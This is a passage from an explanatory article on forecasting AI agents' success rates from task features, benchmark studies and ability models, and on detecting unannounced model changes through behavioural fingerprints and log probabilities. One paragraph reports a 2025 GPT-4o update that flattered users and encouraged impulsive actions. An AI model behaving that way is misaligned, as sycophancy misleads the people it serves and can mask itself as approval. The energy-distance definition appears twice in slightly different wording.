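With one record, the beta estimate is more accurate on average than the raw rate for any true rate between about 0.09 and 0.91. With 24 records, that range narrows to 0.14 to 0.86. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the raw rate is more accurate on average, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5. If most agents succeed on 90% of phone tasks, a prior centered near 0.9 would be a better starting point, but it would also give an untested agent a high score, so the lower end of the interval would matter more.

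Wu and colleagues also tested the prior in a system that revises an agent's written instructions based on how well they have worked. On 40 financial tasks with the system's own scaffold, agents built on two DeepSeek models each completed 28 tasks when the system used Bayesian estimates, but 15 and 18 when it used raw success rates. With another scaffold, one model completed 21 tasks with either method, while the other completed 26 with Bayesian estimates and 23 with raw rates. These results support a prior only indirectly because the study measured completed tasks, not the accuracy of the estimates. Many of the runs with raw rates ended without a valid answer, so much of the difference may come from how the system changed the instructions.

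Even with a prior, enough easily obtained records will outweigh good direct evidence. At a weight of 0.1, an agent with no phone tasks would need 33 perfect records elsewhere to overtake the honest agent's estimate, and 73 to overtake the lower end of its interval. The weight reduces the value of each borrowed record but doesn't limit their total value. This is a problem for honest agents too. After 2,000 spreadsheets, the program can estimate the agent's success rate on spreadsheets very precisely, but it still can't estimate how much contracts differ from spreadsheets. At a weight of 0.1, those spreadsheets would count as 200 contracts.

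The program can instead cap the total weight of borrowed records, for example at two. With a flat prior, that cap limits the estimate for an agent with no direct records to (1 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 0.75, however many successes it has elsewhere, and the lower end of its interval can't exceed 0.29. A cap didn't help in Xia and Wang's test because their formula has no prior. A hierarchical model formalizes this kind of sharing by treating the success rates of related tasks as uncertain quantities with a common structure. *HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used one to estimate coding agents' full benchmark scores from a tenth of the tasks, and it had the lowest average error of the nine methods compared on three of four benchmarks.

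## Predicting success from features of the task

With eight task types, four sets of tools and three prompt styles, the program had 96 cells to fill for each agent. It can avoid most of that work by describing each task by its features, measurable properties such as its type, its length or the tools supplied. A function fitted to the agent's records then gives a probability of success for any combination of features, including those the agent has never faced.

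### A function in place of a table

The usual choice is logistic regression:

P(success) = σ(w0 + w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The list x holds the task's features, and w holds one weight for each. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to the constant w0, and uses σ to convert the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. The sum is the log-odds of success, so raising it by 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

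The program represents a category such as task type by treating one type as the standard and giving every other type a feature that is 1 for tasks of that type and 0 otherwise. Eight task types need seven weights, four tool sets need three, and three prompt styles need two. With w0, that makes 13 parameters instead of one for each of the 96 combinations.

Predicting success from task features takes far fewer records than counting successes separately for each combination. Suppose 480 records are spread evenly over the 96 combinations, five to each, and the agent succeeds about 80% of the time in all of them. The model's 95% interval for each combination is then roughly 0.64 to 0.90, compared with 0.36 to 0.96 from a separate count of four successes in five. The interval for a combination with no records is hardly any wider, at 0.63 to 0.90, because the model uses records from other combinations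 that share its task type, tools or prompt style.

The Bayesian version starts with a prior on the weights, usually a bell curve centered on zero for each one. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the records to give a joint posterior over the weights. The forecast for a task is the average of σ(w0 + w·x) over that posterior. Unlike the beta estimate, this average has no simple formula, but standard software can approximate it. If the prior is very narrow, the weights stay near zero and every task gets a forecast close to the pooled rate. A wider prior lets the forecasts for different task types differ as much as the records support.

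Predicting success from task features solves a problem with borrowing at a fixed weight, which could count 2,000 spreadsheets as 200 contracts. Suppose spreadsheets are the standard type and the program has measured the agent's success rate on them very precisely as 0.90. The weight for contracts is the difference in log-odds between the two types. If its prior has a standard deviation of 1.5, the forecast for a first contract is about 0.83, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.99. More spreadsheets would leave that interval unchanged because they contain no evidence about the difference between the two types.

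Wang and Vassileva's network, described earlier, also adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, but it fills each of its tables separately. If most of an agent's Spanish documents are contracts, the network counts the difficulty of contracts twice, once under language and once under document type. Logistic regression estimates the weights together, so it can attribute the failures to contracts if the agent does well on other Spanish documents.

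Adding up separate effects has a price. Suppose a calculation tool raises an agent's success on spreadsheets from 50% to 90% and makes no difference to contracts, and the program has equally many records of each combination:

| Task | True success rate | Additive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet without the tool | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Spreadsheet with the tool | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Contract without the tool | 0.70 | 0.60 |
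| Contract with the tool | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The model has only one weight for the tool, so it spreads the tool's benefit over both types of task. All four forecasts are wrong by ten points, and more records would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. The program can fix this by adding an interaction feature that is 1 only for spreadsheet tasks with the tool. In the larger example, interactions for every pair of properties would need 41 more weights, and interactions among all three would need another 42, which brings the total number of weights back to 96. A sensible compromise is to include the pairs but give their weights a narrower prior, so that they stay near zero unless many records support them.

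### Task length as the only feature

The best-known forecast of this kind uses a single feature, the time that a skilled person would need for the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls the length at which an agent succeeds half the time its time horizon. Writing t for the length of the task, h for the horizon and s for the steepness of the decline, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

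A logistic regression can predict an agent's success from the logarithm of the task's length, t, with a weight of −s. For an agent with a horizon of 8 hours and s = 0.7, the predicted probability of success is 81% on a one-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 27% on a 32-hour task.

On this curve, an agent with a horizon of 8 hours reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 66 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 41 seconds. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can be trusted with a day's work, though people sometimes read it that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

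METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's November 2026 update on public models is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

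Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With s = 0.7, the forecast probability of success on an eight-hour task is 57% at the central estimate and ranges from 43% to 81% over the interval. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the test suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were often guesses.

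Time horizon estimates also depend on how METR measures human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Typically about four engineers attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid times, METR used an expert's value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10%.

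Such an error in METR's task times matters to a program that forecasts single tasks only if the program measures length differently from METR. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, the horizon would double too, and the ratio t/h would still be correct for any task timed the same way. But a program would normally ask a manager or a language model how long a task should take. If those estimates are half what METR's method would give, the program will treat eight-hour tasks as four-hour ones and overestimate the agent's chance of success.

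### What length leaves out

The same proportional increase in task length can add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of length with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

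Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model adds one adjustment for the family a task belongs to (the 228 tasks form 79 families) and another for the task itself. A third adjustment allows for an agent doing better or worse on a particular task than its general ability and the task's general difficulty would predict.

The setting can matter more than any of these. In OpenAI's October figures, which come from the company's own research work, agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the curve through the middle of each range gives s = 0.66, close to the 0.7 in the example, but a horizon of only about 2.2 hours. An agent with the same steepness and the 12-hour horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 would complete about 72% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The 2.2-hour estimate could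 easily be off, because it rests on two rough points from a changing mix of agents. Still, it is well below 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6.

METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Success rates also drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Results may differ again for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A program can use the slope of a published curve as a starting point, but it has to estimate the horizon from its own agent's records on its own kind of work.

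### Ability and difficulty

Human time is a substitute for what the program needs, which is how hard a task is for an agent. If several agents have attempted the same tasks, their results measure this directly. Test designers have long used item response theory to separate the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty).

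The model assigns each agent one ability and each task one difficulty, and estimates them all together from a table of which agents solved which tasks. An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. The model can fairly compare agents that were given different tasks if enough of the tasks overlap. It would rank agent X above agent Y in the earlier example, where Y led overall only because it got easier tasks.

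Because the model gives each agent a single ability, it ranks the agents in the same order on every task. A program can therefore use it to decide which tasks to keep for a person, but not to choose one agent for contracts and another for spreadsheets. METR's original curves allow some crossing, because each agent has its own steepness. But Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all agents the same steepness predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

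The plain Rasch model also can't predict success on a task that no agent has attempted, because it has no estimate of the task's difficulty. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to coding agents' published results on four benchmarks, then used linear regression to predict each task's difficulty from its features. Some features are embeddings of the task's text. The others are a language model's ratings on 15 questions, such as how easy it is to verify a solution or how much specialist knowledge the task needs.

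The researchers measured discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. On tasks left out of the fitting, the scores were:

| Basis of the forecast | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ratings from the problem statement only | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Ratings and embeddings from all sources | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
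| Rasch model fitted to all results | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The forecasts in the third row use the reference solution and the tests that determine whether the agent succeeded. Benchmark designers have these, but a program about to delegate a task usually doesn't. The second row is closer to the program's situation, with a gain of about six points on three of the benchmarks and none on GSO, which tests whether agents can make software faster. A program could probably improve on that row by also describing the existing code, which it has. The last row is an upper limit that no forecast could reach in practice, because the model already had access to the results it was predicting.

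The first row is well above 0.5 because the scores cover many agents, and knowing which agents are strong separates many successes from failures. For a program that uses only one agent, predicting from that agent's average would score exactly 0.5.

Discrimination also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. A forecaster that gave every success 0.51 and every failure 0.49 would score a perfect 1. This matters for the method of Ge and colleagues, which treats the predicted difficulty as exact. Suppose the features put an agent's chance of success on a task at 95%, but the true difficulty typically differs from the prediction by 1.5 units. The average chance of success over the difficulties the task might have is then only about 90%. Ignoring the error would leave the ranking of such tasks much the same but underestimate the number of failures by about half.

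### Ratings of what a task demands

A single difficulty score doesn't show why a task is hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover knowledge of particular fields. The last two are how unusual the task is and its volume, which is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need and corresponds to the single feature METR uses.

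Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a written guide that describes every level and gives three examples of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and settled their differences. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the questions by level on that scale and leave out any question that is more demanding on another. They fit a logistic curve to the success rates and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

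Unlike an average score, a profile should stay the same when the mix of tasks changes. Llama correctly answered 62% of the questions used to estimate its ability at 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each level, so the ability would stay the same. The estimate also depends only on the model's own results, whereas an ability from the Rasch model can change when other agents are added to the comparison.

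A model's ability profile can explain why it fails a task. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail because of the second scale, and its surplus on the third won't help. In an additive statistical model, the surplus would make up for the shortfall. This may be why Zhou and colleagues forecast success with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent cases where one unmet demand makes failure likely. They trained one forest for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

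They compared it with another forest that used text embeddings and with a language model trained to predict success directly from the question. The table shows discrimination, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones, and in brackets the average gap between forecast and observed success rates:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) |
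| Trained language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) |

When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the score for demand ratings fell to 0.75 (a gap of 0.04), and the scores for the other two predictors fell much further. Each score covers one model at a time, so forecasting the model's average for every question would have scored 0.5. This makes the scores more impressive than similar ones from a comparison across agents.

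Almost all of the questions have a text answer and involve no tools, so the study provides limited evidence about agents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that only a modest number of their benchmarks test anything like an agent's work. The ratings also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks for models trained to reason step by step, which are the most similar to the models in current agents. The researchers suspect that they included too few hard questions to find those models' limits.

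Measurement layouts take the idea of a profile further by making the combination rule explicit. A designer writes down which abilities a task requires and how they combine. For a Spanish contract, the rule might be that the agent must both understand the language and handle the law:

P(success) = σ(Spanish ability − Spanish demand) × σ(legal ability − legal demand).

If the agent's Spanish is two units above the demand and its legal ability is one unit below, the probability of success is 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24. Adding the two differences before applying the logistic function σ would give 0.73.

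The program then puts a prior on each ability and uses Bayes' rule to infer the whole profile from the agent's results. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent either has or lacks each ability, with even odds, and succeeds only if it has every ability the task needs. After it fails one Spanish contract, the chance that it can read Spanish is one in three, as is the chance that it can handle contracts. If it then completes an English contract, we can infer from the two results together, but not from either success rate alone, that it must have failed the first contract because it can't read Spanish.

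Zhou and colleagues observe that profiles of this kind are hard to extend to many tasks because specialists must build the model of abilities and label the test items. Language models can now do much of the labeling, but someone still has to choose the rule for combining abilities, and a wrong rule will attribute failures to the wrong ability. The effort may be worthwhile for a few kinds of task where mistakes have serious consequences.

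### New agents with few records

All of these methods need many records of the agent itself, which is a problem when new models appear every few weeks. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) proposed an early solution in *100 instances is all you need*. They gave a new model about 100 reference questions and used its pattern of right and wrong answers to describe it. A single predictor, trained on the results of older models, combines this pattern with the features of a new question to predict whether the new model will answer it correctly.

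In one test, the predictor learned from the results of ten OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and then forecast the results of four versions of GPT-4. On familiar kinds of question, it did nearly as well as predictors built separately for each version, each of which needed that version's answers to about 26,000 questions. Using more than 100 reference questions improved the forecasts little, and choosing the questions at random worked about as well as several elaborate selection methods.

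On unfamiliar kinds of questions, every method did worse and none was consistently best. In some of those tests, a predictor that ignored the new model's answers did better than one that used them. A hundred answers can show how a new model compares with older ones on known types of work, but they don't replace evidence about a new type.

For an agent, even 100 trial tasks can be expensive. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average run through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They reduce the number of trials by treating an agent's ability as the sum of two parts:

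P(success) = σ(model's ability + scaffold's ability − difficulty).

The program can estimate a new agent's ability before it has attempted any tasks if other agents have used the same model in a different scaffold and the same scaffold with a different model. For unseen pairings of model and scaffold, discrimination was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for forecasts from each task's average success rate. Most of this score comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so it isn't strong evidence that the contributions of model and scaffold are additive. Ge and colleagues warn that they may stop being additive as developers train models for specific scaffolds.

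The program uses the sum as the center of a prior, then updates it with trial tasks. After each result, it picks the task with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast probability of success, because a task that could go either way is the most informative. In a test on 30 unseen pairings, the prior alone estimated ability with an average error of 0.79. With a vague prior and randomly chosen tasks, it took about 10 tasks to get that close. After about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

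An error of 0.79 is still large for a single decision, since it could turn a forecast of 50% into 31% or 69%. The prior is most useful for deciding which new agents are worth trying, and each of those needs a few dozen trials before the program relies on it. The prior doesn't help with a model or scaffold that nobody has tested. The hierarchical model mentioned earlier has a similar purpose, but it estimates an overall benchmark score rather than the chance of success on a particular new task.

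### Predictors outside their training tasks

Predictors of success can perform better on benchmarks than in use. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one kind of task and 30% of another, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. A predictor that recognizes only the kind of task has a discrimination score of 0.81 on the whole benchmark, but within either kind it scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. A program that handles only support tickets faces a single kind of task, so it needs a predictor that can distinguish between tickets.

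This may explain why Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, found much weaker predictions than Zhou and colleagues. They tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a single multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and trained 12 predictors for each model from four kinds of text features. Most of the 492 predictors did only slightly better or worse than a constant forecast, and only a few had a discrimination score near 0.7. Similar features scored 0.81 in Zhou and colleagues' study, which used questions from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty.

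*PredictaBoard* also measures the share of tasks a program can delegate while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, the best combinations could accept a good share of the questions, partly because the strongest model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10%, and was close to zero for every combination at limits stricter than 5%. The shares were lower still when the researchers applied the same predictors to BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems, and the best combinations on one benchmark were not the best on the other.

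*PredictaBoard* cites an earlier exercise in which people used intuition to predict whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly, and did only marginally better than random guessing.

### When agents fail at easy tasks

One objection to all human-chosen features is that language models and people find different things hard. A model may solve a university-level problem and then get simple arithmetic wrong. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues cite research showing that success on difficult items doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, even in the same subject. If so, forecasts based on length, demand ratings or any other measure of human difficulty will be high for some tasks that the agent reliably fails.

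Results on four coding benchmarks give limited support to the usual reply that a predictor can learn features from the text of the task and pick up patterns people wouldn't think of. On SWE-bench Pro, embeddings discriminated slightly better than the language model's ratings (0.75 versus 0.74), and using both raised the score to 0.76. On the other three benchmarks, the ratings discriminated better than the embeddings, and adding embeddings to the ratings changed the score by less than 0.01.

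Learned features also transfer less well than demand ratings. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a trained language model predicted success as well as the demand ratings did on familiar tasks, but it was less accurate and much less well calibrated on new ones. Ge and colleagues found the same when they forecast results on a benchmark they had left out. The ratings scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, embeddings scored 0.67 and 0.72, and combining the two was worse than using the ratings alone. Embeddings probably capture some features specific to a benchmark, such as its writing style, that make predictions on other benchmarks less accurate.

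The objection therefore seems right about individual tasks, and learned features address only a small part of it. It is a weaker argument against using features at all, because features chosen by people still separate successes from failures on unfamiliar work better than the alternatives do. A program could also add the agent's own confidence as a feature, as long as it collects this before the agent starts.

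Surprising failures are easier to handle once they have happened. Nguyen and Fithian's model treats an agent's true success rate on a particular task as a draw from a beta curve centered on the forecast. If q is the forecast from the features and φ (phi) is the number of records that it is worth, the estimate after s successes and f failures is

(φq + s) / (φ + s + f).

With q = 0.5 and φ = 2, the formula gives the beta estimate from the beginning. With q = 0.9 and φ = 4, the estimate for an agent that fails all four attempts at a task expected to be easy drops from 0.90 to 0.45. The program can use the same formula for a whole cell, such as Spanish contracts. While the cell has no results, the forecast comes from the features, and the agent's own results gradually replace it.

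## Updating the estimate when the model changes without notice

If a provider changes a model without notice, the program keeps adding new outcomes to the old counts, so its estimate moves towards the new success rate as slowly as it did when the task mix changed. The program therefore needs a way to detect silent updates and a rule for how much weight to give older records afterwards.

### How much an update can change

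*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the study's first edition, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task and only the usual guess had changed.

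Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On this balanced test, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always answers "prime" would score only 50%, so the 84.0% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice of composites probably explains the discrepancy. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right in March, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. It could have done that by identifying the easy composites and answering "prime" for everything else.

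The same update therefore looks like a loss of 95 points on primes and 33 points on the balanced test, but it would look like a large gain on composites without small factors.

Some of the fall in accuracy came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. In March, asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the instruction no longer produced step-by-step answers, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. For GPT-3.5, the same instruction slightly lowered accuracy in March but raised it by almost 16 points in June. An update can therefore make a program's standard prompt template much more or much less useful.

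The update between March and June made GPT-4 less reliable at coding in a scaffold that ran its output directly, but more reliable in one that cleaned the output first. When its code ran exactly as delivered, GPT-4 solved 26 of 50 programming problems in March and 5 in June. The June version had started adding text around its code, and once a critic removed this formatting, it solved 35, according to the forum thread *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*.

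Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but they found no evidence that it had lost capability. That distinction matters less to someone delegating work, because an agent that has an ability but doesn't use it still fails the task. A better reason not to count the study they reviewed as evidence of silent updates is that OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so developers could tell them apart.

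### Confirmed changes in 2025 and 2026

The clearest cases of silent updates come from providers' own incident reports. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the usual tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It began restoring the earlier version on April 28. A program that counted users' approval as success might have recorded an improvement during those days.

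In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some answers from its Claude models. According to the company's notice, quoted in Simon Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic gave these dates after the faults had ended, and on September 12 its *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. In the worst hour, the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

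A fault that affects a small percentage of requests can affect a large percentage of an agent's tasks. If an agent makes 50 requests per task and a fault hits 1% of requests at random, about 39% of tasks include at least one bad answer. Many agents would recover from a single bad answer, so the success rate would fall by less than 39 percentage points.

The next case involved the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its coding agent and related products:

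| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

When Anthropic introduced the lower effort setting, it explained the change in the product. The bug arrived without notice, after passing human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the short-answer instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which scores fell by 3%. None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which other programs call the model directly. A program using Claude Opus 4.6 in its own scaffold would therefore have been unaffected, while one delegating to Claude Code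 with the same model could have had more failures.

Users' suspicions are weaker evidence. In 2023, many people believed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied it, and Zaharia confirmed that the study by Chen and colleagues did not suggest it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that people might instead notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. In the two Anthropic cases, users were right that quality had fallen, although the company said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Complaints about a model are a good reason to test an agent again, but they don't show how much its success rate has changed.

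### Detecting a change from the model's answers

A program can check for model changes itself instead of waiting for an incident report. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which checks whether a model still answers a fixed set of prompts in the same way. It needs only ordinary access to an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model.

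The monitor first takes a fingerprint of the model. It sends each prompt many times because answers vary from run to run, and converts every answer into an embedding. This takes 800 short requests in all.

A few hours later it takes a second fingerprint and measures how far the answers have moved. For each prompt, the energy distance is

An evaluator can check for an unannounced model change by comparing old and new answers to the same prompts. The energy distance between the two sets of answers is 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers). The subtracted terms account for the variation within each set.

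Suppose a prompt asks for a coin toss, and "heads" and "tails" are 1 apart. If the model answers "heads" 70% of the time in the first fingerprint and 50% in the second, the energy distance is 2 × 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.50 = 0.08. If the shares were the same, it would be 0. The monitor sums the distances across all prompts.

Chance alone produces some distance between the old and new answers, so the monitor runs a permutation test. It pools the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. If 4 of 1,000 splits have a distance that large, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

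A monitor that took a fingerprint every four hours and raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.05 would average a false alarm about every three days, which is too often. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence over time using e-values, which are numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. In a simple scheme for independent tests, each p-value becomes an e-value of 1/(2√p), and the monitor multiplies the e-values together. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Two p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25, which is enough for an alarm. Weaker evidence can also be enough if it persists, since twelve p-values of 0.15 in a row give about 21.

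After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they ran themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and changing one thing at a time. Each change caused exactly one alarm. The monitor detected four of the changes at the next fingerprint: a switch from a Qwen model to a Llama model, an upgrade between Qwen versions, a change in the software that runs the model, and quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect, which would be three days if fingerprints were taken every four hours.

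These were complete changes on quiet, private servers, and partial changes are much harder to detect. If only some requests go to an altered model, the energy distance is proportional to the square of their share. At 16%, the share affected in the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 faults, the distance would be about a fortieth of its full size. At 1%, it would be a ten-thousandth.

### One model, several providers

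Several companies may serve the same open-weight model, and their versions can behave differently. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored Moonshot's Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several providers. Nearly every fingerprint triggered an alarm at DeepInfra, while none did at Moonshot's endpoint.

This could have happened without DeepInfra repeatedly installing new models, since a provider may spread requests over different machines, and differences in hardware, software and server load can all affect a model's output. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it hard to distinguish an endpoint that keeps changing from one that is always somewhat unstable. Stability Monitor did detect at least one discrete change in use. In December 2025 it raised an alarm for the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers.

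The differences between providers were also consistent enough to identify each provider. In a two-day comparison of selected providers, each provider's fingerprints were closer to one another than to any other provider's. A program that switches providers should therefore treat its earlier records as evidence about a similar agent rather than the same one. The fingerprints don't show which provider's version completes more tasks.

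### Cost and access

For each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these log probabilities can be used to detect model changes very cheaply. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. Because these vary a little from request to request, the method averages them over several requests and uses a permutation test to compare earlier averages with later ones.

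The researchers made 290 altered copies of five small models, many only slightly changed, and measured how well each method could tell an altered copy from its original. Log probabilities scored 0.92, repeated algebra questions 0.88 and a comparison of longer text answers 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The log probability method could detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights.

| Method | What the program needs | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
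|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | Log probabilities from the provider | $0.14 |
| Longer text answers to 25 prompts | Text answers | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text answers and an answer key | $332 |

Chauvin and colleagues calculated these costs using the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a Stability Monitor request used 20 input tokens and 5 output tokens, one fingerprint would cost about 10 cents at those prices, and taking one every four hours would cost about $210 a year.

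The cheap method works only where providers return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from the GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocks single-token requests there.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 real endpoints every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

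Comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its past ones can't reveal that the provider was serving the wrong model from the start. Detecting that requires a trusted copy of the advertised model, which outsiders can't get if the model is proprietary. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several such audits and found quantized models especially hard to identify from text. Classifiers trained to distinguish a quantized model's answers from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they also shifted with the hardware and software used to run the model.

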